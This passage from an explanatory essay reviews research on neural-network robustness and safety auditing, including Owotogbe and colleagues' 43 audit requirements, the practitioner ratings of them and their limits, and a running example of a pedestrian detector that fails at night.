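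Pooling the results would not help either. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that evaluations differ in the input changes they apply, the severity of those changes, the data, the scores and the acceptance criteria. Suppose one study reports 10 per cent errors under blur, a second reports 30 per cent under an attack and a third reports 5 per cent in light rain. The average is 15 per cent, but that need not be the error rate of any network under any conditions. Robustness researchers have rarely measured the same thing, so they usually cannot combine results the way medical researchers combine trials that count the same outcome in similar patients.

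Finding out whether better robustness scores lead to fewer dangerous failures also requires new measurements. Taori and colleagues could not learn from published papers how far robustness to artificial image changes carries over to natural ones, so they tested 204 networks on the same sets of images. A similar study for safety would need robustness scores for several systems before release and reliable records of their dangerous failures in service.

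### The defence that operation was out of scope

In fairness to the survey teams, they set out to cover development or verification. Zhang and Li reviewed methods for testing and verifying software, and argued that engineers can check a network with frozen weights before release. Adler and colleagues described two ways to gain confidence in a system, adding a conventional supervisor or improving the network itself, and chose to study the second. Tambon and colleagues restricted their review to algorithms and system structure in transport. They excluded hardware, security and papers that improved performance without any safety guarantee.

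Each of these limits is reasonable. A review of every topic from training data to fleet records would be unmanageable, and IEC 61508 itself relies on careful development to control systematic faults. The teams also did not claim to have solved the problem. Tambon and colleagues stated that no method yet existed for certifying machine-learning software, where certifying means that a third party confirms in writing that a product meets its requirements.

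Verification before release cannot replace measurement in use, because the operational profile can change even when the weights do not. Zhang and Li later worked with Yang on robustness in operation, comparing networks by the distances between their outputs.

The empty cells in Zhang and Li's mapping reflect the literature only up to 2018, so they may not show what is still missing. Owotogbe and colleagues, whose search ran to February 2026, require auditors to state which tool and version they used and with what settings. This requirement addresses part of the missing work on test configurations, but it is not evidence that auditors follow it.

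### Forty-three requirements and 128 practitioners

A robustness test produces a result, such as accuracy in artificial fog. In a robustness audit, someone judges whether the available evidence supports a stated claim about the system. Owotogbe and colleagues asked what any procedure for such audits should include. They call the answers *meta-requirements* because each applies to a class of audit procedures and leaves the choice of tests open.

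The review collected 2,890 records and kept 74 studies. Its searches required a word such as "engineer" or "stakeholder" together with "interview" or "survey", which reduced irrelevant results but, as the review acknowledges, may have excluded technical work on robustness. The 74 studies are therefore a better guide to how people organise audits than to how researchers measure failures.

The team derived 43 requirements in 16 categories from these studies. For example, an audit should define the claim, the boundary of the system and any justified exclusions. The test data should cover the relevant operating conditions. The system should be reassessed when its data, users or surroundings change, and monitoring should raise an alert when an indicator crosses a set threshold.

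The team then asked practitioners to rate each of the 43 requirements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They invited 1,720 people and received 143 responses, of which they kept 128. Of the resulting 5,504 ratings, 81.20 per cent were a 4 or a 5. The team classed 41 requirements as strongly supported, meaning a median rating of at least 4 and agreement in at least 75 per cent of ratings. The other two, on deciding which stakeholders to involve most and on changing how a network is trained, fell slightly short of 75 per cent.

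Two respondents pointed out in written comments that a system may depend on models, data or services from other companies, which an auditor may be unable to inspect. Their comments led to a new requirement, bringing the final list to 44, but nobody rated the new one. It bears on the neglected problem of common cause failure. For example, a car maker might buy two pedestrian detectors from different suppliers as a safeguard, without knowing that both suppliers started from the same trained model.

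The ratings show that the list seems sensible to people who work with AI, but they are weaker evidence of what experienced auditors think. About 40 per cent of the respondents had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness, and another 41 per cent had one to three years. Only 42 of the 128 said they had taken part in an AI robustness audit or assessment, and 57 per cent were aged 18 to 24.

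Many of the requirements are also hard to oppose. Few people would deny that auditors should check their data for errors, and 87.5 per cent agreed. For each requirement, no more than 11 per cent of ratings expressed disagreement. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have tired of rating 43 statements, or rated them favourably because robustness and good governance sound desirable.

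Even unanimous agreement among experts would not show that the requirements work in an audit. The car maker from the previous section tested its pedestrian detector on daytime images, but the detector missed people mostly at night. If an auditor applied the requirements to this case, the one on data coverage would probably expose the missing night images. The auditor would also find that the maker had stated an acceptable result, 95 per cent. The requirements say that acceptance criteria should suit the domain, but they provide no way to calculate whether 95 per cent is enough.

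Monitoring poses a similar problem. The maker could track how often the detector's confidence drops and send an alert when the figure crosses a set threshold. That would satisfy much of the monitoring requirement, even if the detector missed pedestrians while reporting high confidence. No requirement specifies how to check, without labels, whether the detector was right.

Owotogbe and colleagues say they have not tested the requirements in real audits. They suggest giving several auditors the same system and comparing the evidence they request and the conclusions they reach, with and without the list of requirements. Auditors who follow the same list could agree and still overlook the same fault, so a stricter trial would use systems with known faults and count how many each group found. Researchers would have to follow audited systems into service to learn whether those that pass fail less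 often.
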